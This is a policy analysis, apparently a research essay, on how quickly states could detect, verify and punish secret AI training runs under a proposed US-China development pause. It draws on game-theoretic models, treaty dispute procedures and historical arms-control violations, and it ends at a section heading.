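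When countries have equally capable models, catch-up time is zero because any secret progress puts the violator ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to settle the competition. A "12-month" decisive lead in the table below is the progress a country makes in the first 12 months of development at full speed. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret program can make this much progress in less than 12 months.

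| Rival | Response window at the start (months) | Window after two years (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from learning | 12.0 | 5.74 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from learning | 7.6 | 2.60 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no learning | 4.4 | 1.22 | cannot begin |
| Equal, 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 | 1.71 | cannot begin |
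| Equal, 9-month lead decisive | 9.0 | 2.72 | 5.7 |
| Equal, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 3.86 | 12.4 |
| Equal, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 6.52 | 22.8 |

Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would take six months to catch up. That is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months, so on that estimate the two countries could not sustain even the start of an agreement at Gan's monitoring cost. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, and they could sustain it. Whether any agreement is possible would then depend on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response.

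The leader may also be the one to cheat. In the main example, Gan assumes the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond. If new chips shorten this period too, and a lead of 12 months is decisive, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

### Would the injured country restart?

Gan acknowledges that the values assigned to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The dates are quite sensitive to them. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, the payoffs would be 6.4 for a breakout, 4.3 for cooperation and 2.2 for a race. Monitoring would then need a 50 percent chance of timely discovery, the critical window would be 8.9 months, and cooperation would end at about month 11. Giving the leader 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of 50 has almost the same effect, because the follower then gains less from cooperating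 and more from a successful breakout.

The threat to resume development also has to be believable, as it is in the main example, where racing is better than waiting by 0.4. But Gan's simulation of AI development uses much higher risks than the game. In the simulation, two countries that race from the start have an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent if both keep to a 36-month pause. If the game used these figures, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

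Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Assuming a much safer technology does not make the agreement last either. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28 percent, the threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

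Roberts points out that the United States would not have answered Russian violations of the ban on biological weapons by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969, because it did not want such weapons and preferred other means of deterrence. A state that regards superintelligent AI as a danger to itself would also need a means of deterrence other than building it.

### What the violator loses on discovery

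Iklé doubted that restoration would deter cheating, but in Gan's model it does, because the violator values the agreement. Gan's follower gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and falls to 1.0 if its cheating brings the race back. To a government that signed in bad faith and expected no benefit from restraint, cooperation might be worth only 1.0. It would then lose nothing by returning to the race, as in Iklé's "tails we're even", and only the certainty of being discovered in time would remove its incentive to cheat.

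If a violator discovered in time lost another 1.0 through sanctions or other measures, the required chance of discovery would fall from 32 to 22 percent. The critical window would be 4.4 months, and cooperation could last until about month 31. This assumes that the injured country is willing to impose the penalty and can do so with little loss to itself.

Gan's game has no such penalties, and nobody in it can halt the violator's program. A country that fears the model would value the ability to halt the program, because it could then prevent the model without joining a race. But halting the program might, on its own, deter less than resuming development. If the parties shut down the secret program and then simply returned to the pause, the violator's payoff would be roughly 2.5 if discovered and 3.2 if not. It would lose nothing by trying except the money it wasted. The violator has to lose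 something besides its project, such as chips, trade or its place in the agreement.

In the game, a successful breakout is also final, so a response that arrives one day after the follower catches up achieves nothing. In practice, trade sanctions or a loss of allies could still reduce what the violator gained. If the violator considered a penalty of 0.7 certain and inescapable, it would lower the breakout payoff to 2.5 and remove the temptation, even if the violation were not discovered in time. Slow responses are therefore more useful than the model implies, unless the breakout puts the violator beyond their reach.

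Finally, in Gan's game, every finding of cheating is correct. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, allow for false accusations. In their model, a country complies only if compliance is worth more than evasion after accounting for the chance of being falsely accused. If a compliant country in Gan's game had a 20 percent chance of a false finding that set off a race, its payoff for complying would drop from 2.5 to 2.2. The chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating would then rise from 32 to 45 percent.

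### What counts as a decisive lead

The deadline for restarting assumes that the leader suffers a serious loss as soon as the follower overtakes it. The simulation does not support this assumption if the race is to build the first AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the entire 36-month pause, the follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6.

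*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures an agreement's stability by how much a country raises its chance of winning the race by defecting first. By this measure, the follower in Gan's main example has almost no reason to cheat, and the leader could take years to respond. This does not hold for equal rivals. If neither learns from the other and the race goes to the first to finish, a secret program can still win, and the countries can cooperate only until month 22.8.

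A temporary lead might also be enough. For example, the follower could use its better models for a cyberattack on the leader's data centers before the leader could recover. In that case, the leader would have to act before the follower overtook it, and possibly earlier, since the attack could make restarting impossible.

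## Treaty texts: deadlines for consultation and inspection

Gan treats the delay between discovery and response as a single number, a month or two in most of the examples. Under a treaty, the delay would be a series of steps. The accuser asks a question, the suspect answers, a council votes, inspectors travel to the site, and the council votes again on what they found. Arms control treaties set time limits for some of these steps, but negotiators chose those limits for chemical plants, enrichment halls and test sites.

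### What existing treaties allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the most detailed procedures. A state that receives a question about its compliance has ten days to answer. The accuser can also skip the question and demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the suspect may vote. The suspect gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, while it negotiates the boundary of the inspection and shields unrelated secrets. The inspectors have 84 hours inside unless the suspect agrees to more. On this timetable, they could enter five days after the notice and finish eight and a half days after it.

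Nuclear inspectors can move faster. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that many states have adopted, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to give only 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours' notice to enter another building on a site its inspectors are already visiting. The agency normally has to let the state explain itself before asking for access, but it can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

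The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a timetable for disputes over access to suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request to agree on access or a substitute for it. If they could not agree, a commission of the deal's eight members had 7 days to advise on a solution, which needed at least five votes, and Iran then had 3 days to carry it out. Critics objected that the total of 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary, replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. A training run leaves no such traces, because its operator can delete the logs, copy the weights to a disk and return the chips to permitted work.

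An underground nuclear test is a better comparison here because its aftershocks and radioactive gases soon fade. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, gives a suspected state 48 hours to answer a question and the treaty's council 96 hours to vote on a request for an inspection. Inspectors must arrive within six days of that request.

### The timetable in the draft AI agreement

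The dispute procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is a shortened version of the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A party with a concern notifies the suspected party and the agreement's Executive Council. The suspected party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, rather than the convention's 10. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter deadline because digital developments spread quickly, and they accept that even 5 days may be too long.

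If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council calls for one, the suspect has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Other parties may watch the site during those hours and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council then finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, order the violator to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

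The articles on disputes and inspections set no deadline for the council's votes and no limit on the length of an inspection. The table uses fairly optimistic guesses of one day for each vote and the convention's 84 hours for the inspection. It also assumes that the accuser complains as soon as the run begins and that the suspect uses all the time it is allowed.

| Step | Limit in the draft | Days since the complaint | 3-day run | 29-day run |
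|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 1.5 | half done | 5% done |
| Suspect explains itself | 5 days | 5 | finished | 17% done |
| Council approves an inspection | none (1 day assumed) | 6 | finished | 21% done |
| Inspectors get access | 24 hours | 7 | finished | 24% done |
| Inspectors finish | none (3.5 days assumed) | 10.5 | finished | 36% done |
| Council rules on the violation | none (1 day assumed) | 11.5 | finished | 40% done |

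With 100,000 H100s, a violator could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, long before it had to acknowledge the complaint. With 10,000 chips it would finish in three days, while the accuser was still waiting for an explanation. Only the 29-day run on 1,000 chips would outlast the procedure, and the accuser would still have to complain by about day 17 to get a ruling before the run ended. Asking for an inspection straight away would save five days, so the accuser could complain as late as day 22. In either case, the council would still have to choose a response, and someone would have to carry it out.

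How much of this counts as response time depends on when the accuser is sure. If it already has convincing intelligence, confirmation comes at the start and all 11.5 days are decision time. If it needs the inspection to be sure, confirmation comes on day 10.5, decision time is only one day, and the time left has by then fallen to 18.5 days.

The shortest runs need so many chips that they would probably take place in declared data centers, where the parties would not have to rely on this timetable. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP. The agreement's technical body could order a pause if its monitoring of an approved run showed worrying capabilities. The inspectors could notice an unapproved seven-hour run while it was happening, but they might not be able to stop it if the host government wanted it to continue.

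### A suspect with a veto

The draft's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would approve inspections only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement or a call for sanctions against it. Scher and colleagues borrowed the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, and the suspected country has no vote.

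Each country would have a veto over inspections because the agreement cannot work without both, and neither is likely to join if others can use the agreement against it. To partly compensate for the veto, each would run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services, and would receive everything the technical body learned. A veto could therefore keep inspectors out of a building without preventing the other country from reaching its own conclusion. The veto might even help the other country reach one, because an innocent government with military secrets in the building could offer a restricted visit, so refusing any visit would look guilty.

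*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's researchers also helped with, has the same deadlines but no such veto. It is published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. A majority can approve an inspection, so the United States would need seven other votes to inspect a site in China. This removes the single veto but adds lobbying, and the text does not limit how long the lobbying may take.

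A time limit would be easy to add. The same text gives the council 24 hours to seek consensus before it must vote, but only on technical changes, such as a new training threshold. The test-ban treaty's 96-hour limit is a precedent for a deadline on the inspection vote itself. A deadline would help less in an agreement with two members and a consensus rule, because a suspect could vote no on time. The drafters would also have to copy the convention's default, so that the inspection would go ahead despite silence or a lone objection.

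In both versions, the inspected party and the accuser must also each approve the inspectors, and the technical staff are supposed to keep lists of acceptable people. Approval would add no delay if the parties agreed on the lists in advance, but arguments over names during a crisis could easily take longer than the 24 hours allowed for access.

### Acting without the council

If the council is blocked, the draft still lets any party take Protective Actions on its own. The party needs "credible evidence" that someone is developing or about to develop artificial superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Protective Actions are a last resort, so trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but the draft makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive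 situations".

The draft does not define either term. Since most training runs in Epoch AI's table lasted under six months, and sanctions seldom work in that time, an accuser could call almost any active run time-sensitive. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would need credible evidence that a run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training, but would not have to show what the model was for. A weekend of reinforcement learning on a downloaded model could fall under this presumption.

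On paper, then, decision time can be as short as one government needs to make up its mind. The draft offers no other way to respond to the three-day run at a hidden site. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days because they hope parties will wait for the council's ruling before acting, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

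The consensus rule makes this problem worse. A suspect on the council can veto the inspection and the sanctions, which leaves the accuser to accept the violation, impose its own sanctions or attack the suspect's data center, which the suspect cannot veto. The council is supposed to review every Protective Action afterwards, but the attacker can veto any finding against itself. The draft also asks parties not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. A government that believed it had been complying would have little reason to honor that promise after an airstrike.

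### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. Six of the eight include challenge inspections, and most of the other measures are variations on a few ideas, such as on-site inspectors, chip registries and satellite surveillance. The comparison leaves out proposals that deal mainly with institutions and does not examine how an agreement would settle disputes or punish violations, so it offers little on how governments would decide what to do after inspectors report.

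If monitoring fails at a declared site, their last resort is to shut down the whole facility, which they regard as reliable because the operator can cut the power to every chip from one point. A shutdown would be very fast if a company had cheated and its government wanted to stop it. If the government itself is the violator, the operator will probably follow its orders, and the other parties need a way to shut down the chips without the operator's help.

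Proposals that build on existing diplomacy focus more on communication. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would set up a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and would provide for consultation and review after an incident. For military AI, it would adapt existing channels between the two countries' armed forces, including the Defense Telephone Link. Already knowing whom to call can save hours or days, which matters when a deadline is only 36 hours long.

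### How far the real channels have come

The United States and China have begun to build such a channel, but for AI incidents rather than violations. After the two countries' leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. The United States had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks.

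Both governments had announced their agreement to set up a channel within six days. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House referred to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents". "SI" is Trump's term, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a dispute over scope. The Associated Press reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if one country sabotaged or struck the other's data centers.

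Progress since then is hard to measure. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said the dialogue had been launched. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

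Even a well-staffed incident channel would need changes before it could handle violations. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A complaint about a violation would instead come from the accuser, and the suspected country may prefer not to answer. The channel could carry such a complaint, but neither country has promised to reply within any fixed time.

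American, Chinese and other researchers are working on an earlier stage of the problem. In a paper the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, Shih and colleagues discuss how governments could turn goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check. They consider three ways of checking these claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. Such tools could shorten later disputes. If both governments accepted the same measurement of a training run, the suspected government would find it harder to spend its five days arguing about the method.

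### What a quick consultation can achieve

Some accusations will be mistaken, and a phone call may be enough to clear them up. Outsiders might take a data center serving millions of users for one training a model. Honest developers can also miscount. The draft measures FLOP either as equivalent 16-bit operations or as total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so a run that its developer put at 9 × 10²³ might be over the limit. The suspect could settle such a case in a day by opening its records to inspectors. It might lie just as quickly, but inspectors could check its account against the site's power use and the chips' logs.

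The easiest violation to stop is one that the suspect government did not know about. Under the draft, a government that discovers a forbidden run on its territory must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. If the United States told China about a Chinese company's secret cluster, or China told the United States about an American one, local police could reach the site within hours. A foreign sanction or cyberattack would probably be slower and riskier. This works only if the government is willing to act, and the accuser may not know in advance whether the company is acting alone.

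A government that disputes the accusation could still agree to pause the run while the parties investigate. Because developers save checkpoints, a five-day pause would delay an innocent project by about five days and do little other harm. A violator racing to finish would find the pause much harder to accept, so the request would also help test the government's intentions. A verified pause would give the parties time to investigate without the run advancing.

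The draft does not require a suspect to pause when it receives a complaint. An automatic pause would remove most of the danger from slow votes, but a hostile party could abuse it. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and if each led to a five-day pause at the same site, that site would be idle for 100 days. A penalty for frivolous complaints would help, but only if the parties could agree on which complaints were frivolous.

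Asking questions also warns the suspect, which may then add chips, move the latest checkpoint or destroy evidence. To avoid this, the Additional Protocol lets the IAEA request access without asking questions first. The draft agreement's right to search people and vehicles would help preserve evidence after the council had called for an inspection, and it would be hard to hide the movement of 1,000 H100s, which would fill about 125 eight-chip servers. A copy of the weights is much easier to move, and the inspection article does not mention cutting the site's network connection, so the suspect could send the file elsewhere during the search. An accuser that mainly fears the finished model might reasonably prefer to prepare a stronger response in secret before asking questions.

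Written limits are also weak evidence of what a suspect will do. The draft requires it to grant access within 24 hours, but if it refuses, the next step is another decision by the same council. A suspect can also meet every deadline with a useless answer, for example by acknowledging the complaint after 35 hours and sending a vague denial on the fifth day. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand a challenge inspection since 1997, but by 2025 none had used it, so nobody knows whether a government with something to hide would let inspectors in after 108 hours.

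## Historical cases: how long governments took to act on cheating

Even a treaty that gives its members 96 hours to vote on an inspection cannot make them willing to punish a violator. In four disputes over nuclear agreements, the dates are clear enough to show how long governments took to act.

### Four violations and their dates

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union build large early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward, because one in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defense. In July 1983, US intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, over 700 kilometers from the nearest border. In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. Koch and colleagues date the first American countermeasure to May 1986, when Reagan stopped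 observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on strategic weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989.

North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992. Inspectors soon found that their samples did not match the declaration, which suggested hidden plutonium. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency formally found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1, 1993, and first penalized it on June 10, 1994, by suspending most technical assistance.

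In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008. The United States declared a violation in July 2014 and announced economic and military measures in December 2017.

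An official finding is the closest public equivalent of confirmation, although a government may privately be sure earlier. In the table, a penalty is any step meant to make the violator worse off, so demands and statements of concern don't count. Each interval starts from the event in the previous column.

| Violation | First evidence | Official finding | First penalty | Compliance restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
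| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984 (6 months) | May 1986 (28 months) | Promised September 1989 (40 months) |
| North Korea's plutonium | Mid-1992 | April 1993 (about 9 months) | June 1994 (14 months) | No |
| Iran's enrichment | August 2002 | September 2005 (37 months) | December 2006 (15 months) | No; a new deal replaced the demands in 2015 |
| Russia's INF missile | 2008 | July 2014 (about 6 years) | December 2017 (41 months) | No; the treaty ended in August 2019 |

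Even in the fastest case, 14 months passed between the finding and the first penalty. In that time, a violator of an AI agreement could complete four consecutive 90-day training runs.

The first penalties were also weak. The IAEA continued its medical assistance to North Korea, and the UN did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test and 13 years after the finding. None of Reagan's 1986 measures specifically targeted the radar, and he promised not to deploy more strategic missile warheads than the Soviet Union had.

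Two of the violators had already got much of what they wanted. Iran announced its first enriched uranium in April 2006, eight months before the sanctions, and Russia deployed its missile a year before the American measures.

Governments were much quicker to complain. The United States brought up the radar with Soviet officials within a few months of finding it. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply 40 days after the IAEA's finding.

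### What took the time

The Krasnoyarsk radar was too big to hide, with one building 270 feet tall, so Soviet officials disputed its purpose. They said that it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge compliance before it began operating. Three members of Congress who visited in 1987 doubted the first claim but partly accepted the second, because construction was still at an early stage. A government accused of illegal AI training could similarly argue that the chips are doing permitted work and that the run has not yet crossed the limit.

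Russia's missile was harder to judge. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in a 2018 statement (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*) that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. Proving the violation required showing that both sets of tests used the same missile.

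Showing this in public risked revealing how the United States knew. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the Americans had detected the tests. Washington did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and Russia did not admit that it existed until then. Podvig and Woolf (2019) argue in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that this piecemeal disclosure made the dispute harder to settle. The treaty's commission did not discuss the missile until late 2016, and the two sides never agreed on the basic facts, although they had done so over Krasnoyarsk. American officials maintained that they had told Russia more than enough to identify the missile.

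An accuser in an AI dispute would have the same problem if its evidence came from a spy or a hacked network. Chip records that inspectors from both countries had collected would be much easier to show to others.

Allies and other treaty members also had their own interests. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states little in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. Many US allies had also come to distrust American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to substantiate its claims that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons. Roberts added that some allies probably found it more convenient to question the evidence than to join in punishment.

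Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council that shares this reluctance can veto action. China had made clear that it would not accept sanctions on North Korea. It abstained even on the Council's mild request of May 1993, which passed by 13 votes to none, with Pakistan also abstaining.

Some of the delay came from negotiations that seemed to be working. In 2003, Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and the IAEA's board held back its finding until Iran had resumed related work in August 2005. The crisis with North Korea eased when former President Jimmy Carter visited in June 1994. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors in exchange for less dangerous ones and deliveries of fuel oil. Both pauses slowed a weapons program, so the delay had some benefit. Talks with Russia achieved much less. The White House counted more than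 30 meetings over nearly six years without any change in Russia's position.

The United States also hesitated for fear of losing the INF Treaty. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, warned that withdrawal would help Russia by freeing it to deploy the missile openly. He proposed giving Russia about six months to correct the violation and then testing a system for detecting cruise missiles in Eastern Europe. Thomas Moore, a former Republican Senate aide, agreed in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* that canceling the treaty would help only Russia at that point, but he thought delaying damaged the credibility of arms control. The United States waited, Russia deployed the missile anyway, and the treaty ended.

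When both sides valued an agreement enough, they could avoid a dispute. START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The treaty required a new type to look different, but the RS-24 did not, so the two governments agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the United States made a political decision not to pursue the matter, although the change let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have.

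Disagreements within a single government also cause delays. Reagan asked the Defense Department for possible responses to Soviet violations in June 1985, almost two years after the discovery of the radar. The department took 11 months to answer, and the State and Defense Departments disagreed about whether to abandon the SALT II limits. Governments could do much of the work of choosing a response before anyone cheats. Koch and colleagues recommend identifying likely violations in advance and deciding as far as possible how to respond, though they admit this is politically awkward.

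### Snapback: an automatic penalty after a six-year wait

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was an attempt to solve the veto problem. It lifted UN sanctions, and under the Security Council's normal rules Russia or China could have vetoed their return. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any participant could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, which would bring the sanctions back. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the procedure as a veto-proof path to restoring the sanctions.

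Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions returned on September 28. During the 30 days, the three governments could also have stopped the process by telling the Council that the issue was resolved, according to Skadden's law firm briefing *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025). The wait was therefore mainly a last chance to bargain. The three governments planned to use it for talks with Iran about extending the deadline for snapback, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*.

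The Europeans had waited more than six years before giving notice. Iran began openly exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States had left it. For much of that time, the Europeans had hoped to revive the deal. By the time they gave notice, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The power to trigger snapback was due to expire on October 18, 2025, and a lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought this had probably determined the timing. The procedure gave the Council 30 days to act after receiving notice, but it didn't require anyone to give notice.

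Automatic procedures can also lead to arguments about who may use them. In 2020, the United States tried to trigger snapback despite having left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members denied that the notice was valid, and the UN did not restore the sanctions, according to a statement in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports that in 2025 Iran argued that the Europeans had lost their right to complain and had skipped earlier steps in the dispute procedure. This time the sanctions returned, but Russia and China sided with Iran, and sanctions are weaker when two large economies reject them.

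An AI agreement could copy the reversed default, but it would need a shorter wait. A violator with 1,000 H100s could train up to the draft agreement's limit in 29 days, so a 30-day snapback would come too late even if a party complained on the first day. A three-day wait would be short enough if the penalty then worked quickly. The drafters might also require a party to give notice within a fixed time of confirming a violation, since the longest delay in Iran's case came before notice was given. A government could still avoid that deadline by declining to call its evidence conclusive.

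### What comparative studies conclude

Koch and colleagues compare Krasnoyarsk and North Korea with German rearmament after the First World War and Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors from 1991 to 2003. Only in the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute did the violator return to compliance without a war. Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be how much each side cares. In the other three cases, the violator usually cared more about cheating than the enforcers did about stopping it, and the enforcers grew tired. Britain and France had largely lost interest in enforcing German disarmament by 1927, and several members of the Security Council came to want normal trade with Iraq.

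The same study finds bilateral agreements easier to enforce. The United States could keep demanding the radar's removal for six years without having to persuade its allies, who doubted that the violation was serious. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that began with only the United States and China, although the accuser would have no partners to share the burden of a response.

Accounts differ somewhat on why the Soviet Union gave in. Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and the rest to Gorbachev's rise to power. Podvig and Woolf agree that firmness probably helped, but they put more weight on clear evidence and on both governments' wish to conclude further arms treaties. The United States had warned that it could not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons while the radar remained. Roberts, looking at the record up to 2001, found few examples of restored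 compliance except where the violator's regime had changed, as in Russia. Even Gorbachev spent more than four years trying to keep the radar. Other governments cannot arrange a change of leadership in the violating country during a training run.

These studies are better evidence about why enforcement fails than about how fast it can work. Koch and colleagues chose violations that lasted for years so they could follow how each side reacted to the other. Historians are also less likely to study disputes that officials settled quietly in a few weeks.

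### Would a shorter deadline make governments faster?

Governments may respond faster to cheating on an AI agreement than they did in the historical cases, because the people responding then thought they had time. The ABM Treaty restricted large radars partly because they took about five to seven years to build, so a violation would be visible long before a missile defense was ready. According to Podvig and Woolf, US-Russian treaties normally leave enough time for an adequate response even to a significant violation. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that Russia's new missile would not give it a significant military advantage. A government that believed its rival was a month from a decisive lead in AI would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

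Governments have sometimes acted together quickly. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, the Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo within four days. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on April 7, 2018, the United States, Britain and France carried out air strikes within a week. Syria belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so this was a collective response to a suspected treaty violation. The three governments did not wait for international inspectors, who took almost a year to publish their conclusions.

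Both cases had visible victims, which a secret training run would not. A closer comparison is the cutoff of North Korea's fuel oil in 2002. On October 16, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment program. Twenty-nine days later, on November 14, the consortium that delivered the oil under the 1994 agreement decided to stop, starting with the December shipment. It did not need a Security Council vote, and it only had to withhold something it was already supplying. A cutoff of cloud computing would have the same advantages.

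North Korea responded almost as quickly. On December 12, it announced that it would end the freeze on its reactors, and on December 27 it ordered the inspectors to leave. As a result of the cutoff, the other governments lost their ability to monitor the plutonium program within six weeks. A country that violated an AI agreement could likewise expel inspectors from its declared data centers, so its accusers would need to prepare for this before imposing a penalty.

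Governments can respond quickly and still act too late. In May 1994, North Korea began hurriedly removing the fuel from a reactor whose history the IAEA wanted to check. The Security Council called for immediate consultations on May 30, and the IAEA's board imposed a penalty on June 10. Both acted within weeks, but by then North Korea had removed the fuel in a way that made the check impossible.

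*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the history of arms control to AI. It similarly concludes that finding a training run only after the violator has trained and copied the model gives the other parties information but no warning. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or a loss of market access.

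With such preparation, strong evidence and no veto, it seems possible for governments to decide within one to four weeks. Without them, past cases give little reason to expect a penalty within a year. Four weeks would be enough for a five-month run on 100,000 chips if the other parties confirmed it early. For a 29-day run, even if governments decided within a week, they would need to confirm the run by about day 20, and the response would have only a day or two to work.

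## Economic studies: how long sanctions and export controls take to bite

Once a government has decided to impose an economic penalty, it can do so quickly. On January 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department changed its policy on selling advanced chips to China, effective the same day. American law exempts such rules from public notice and waiting periods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs US export controls, announced another chip rule on November 15 and put it into force four days later.

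The effects usually take much longer. In February 2022, the United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's foreign reserves within four days of the invasion of Ukraine. The ruble crashed when markets opened but recovered within about two months, and the war continued. A training run that already has its chips and electricity depends on the exchange rate even less than an army does.

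### Success rates and the threats that worked

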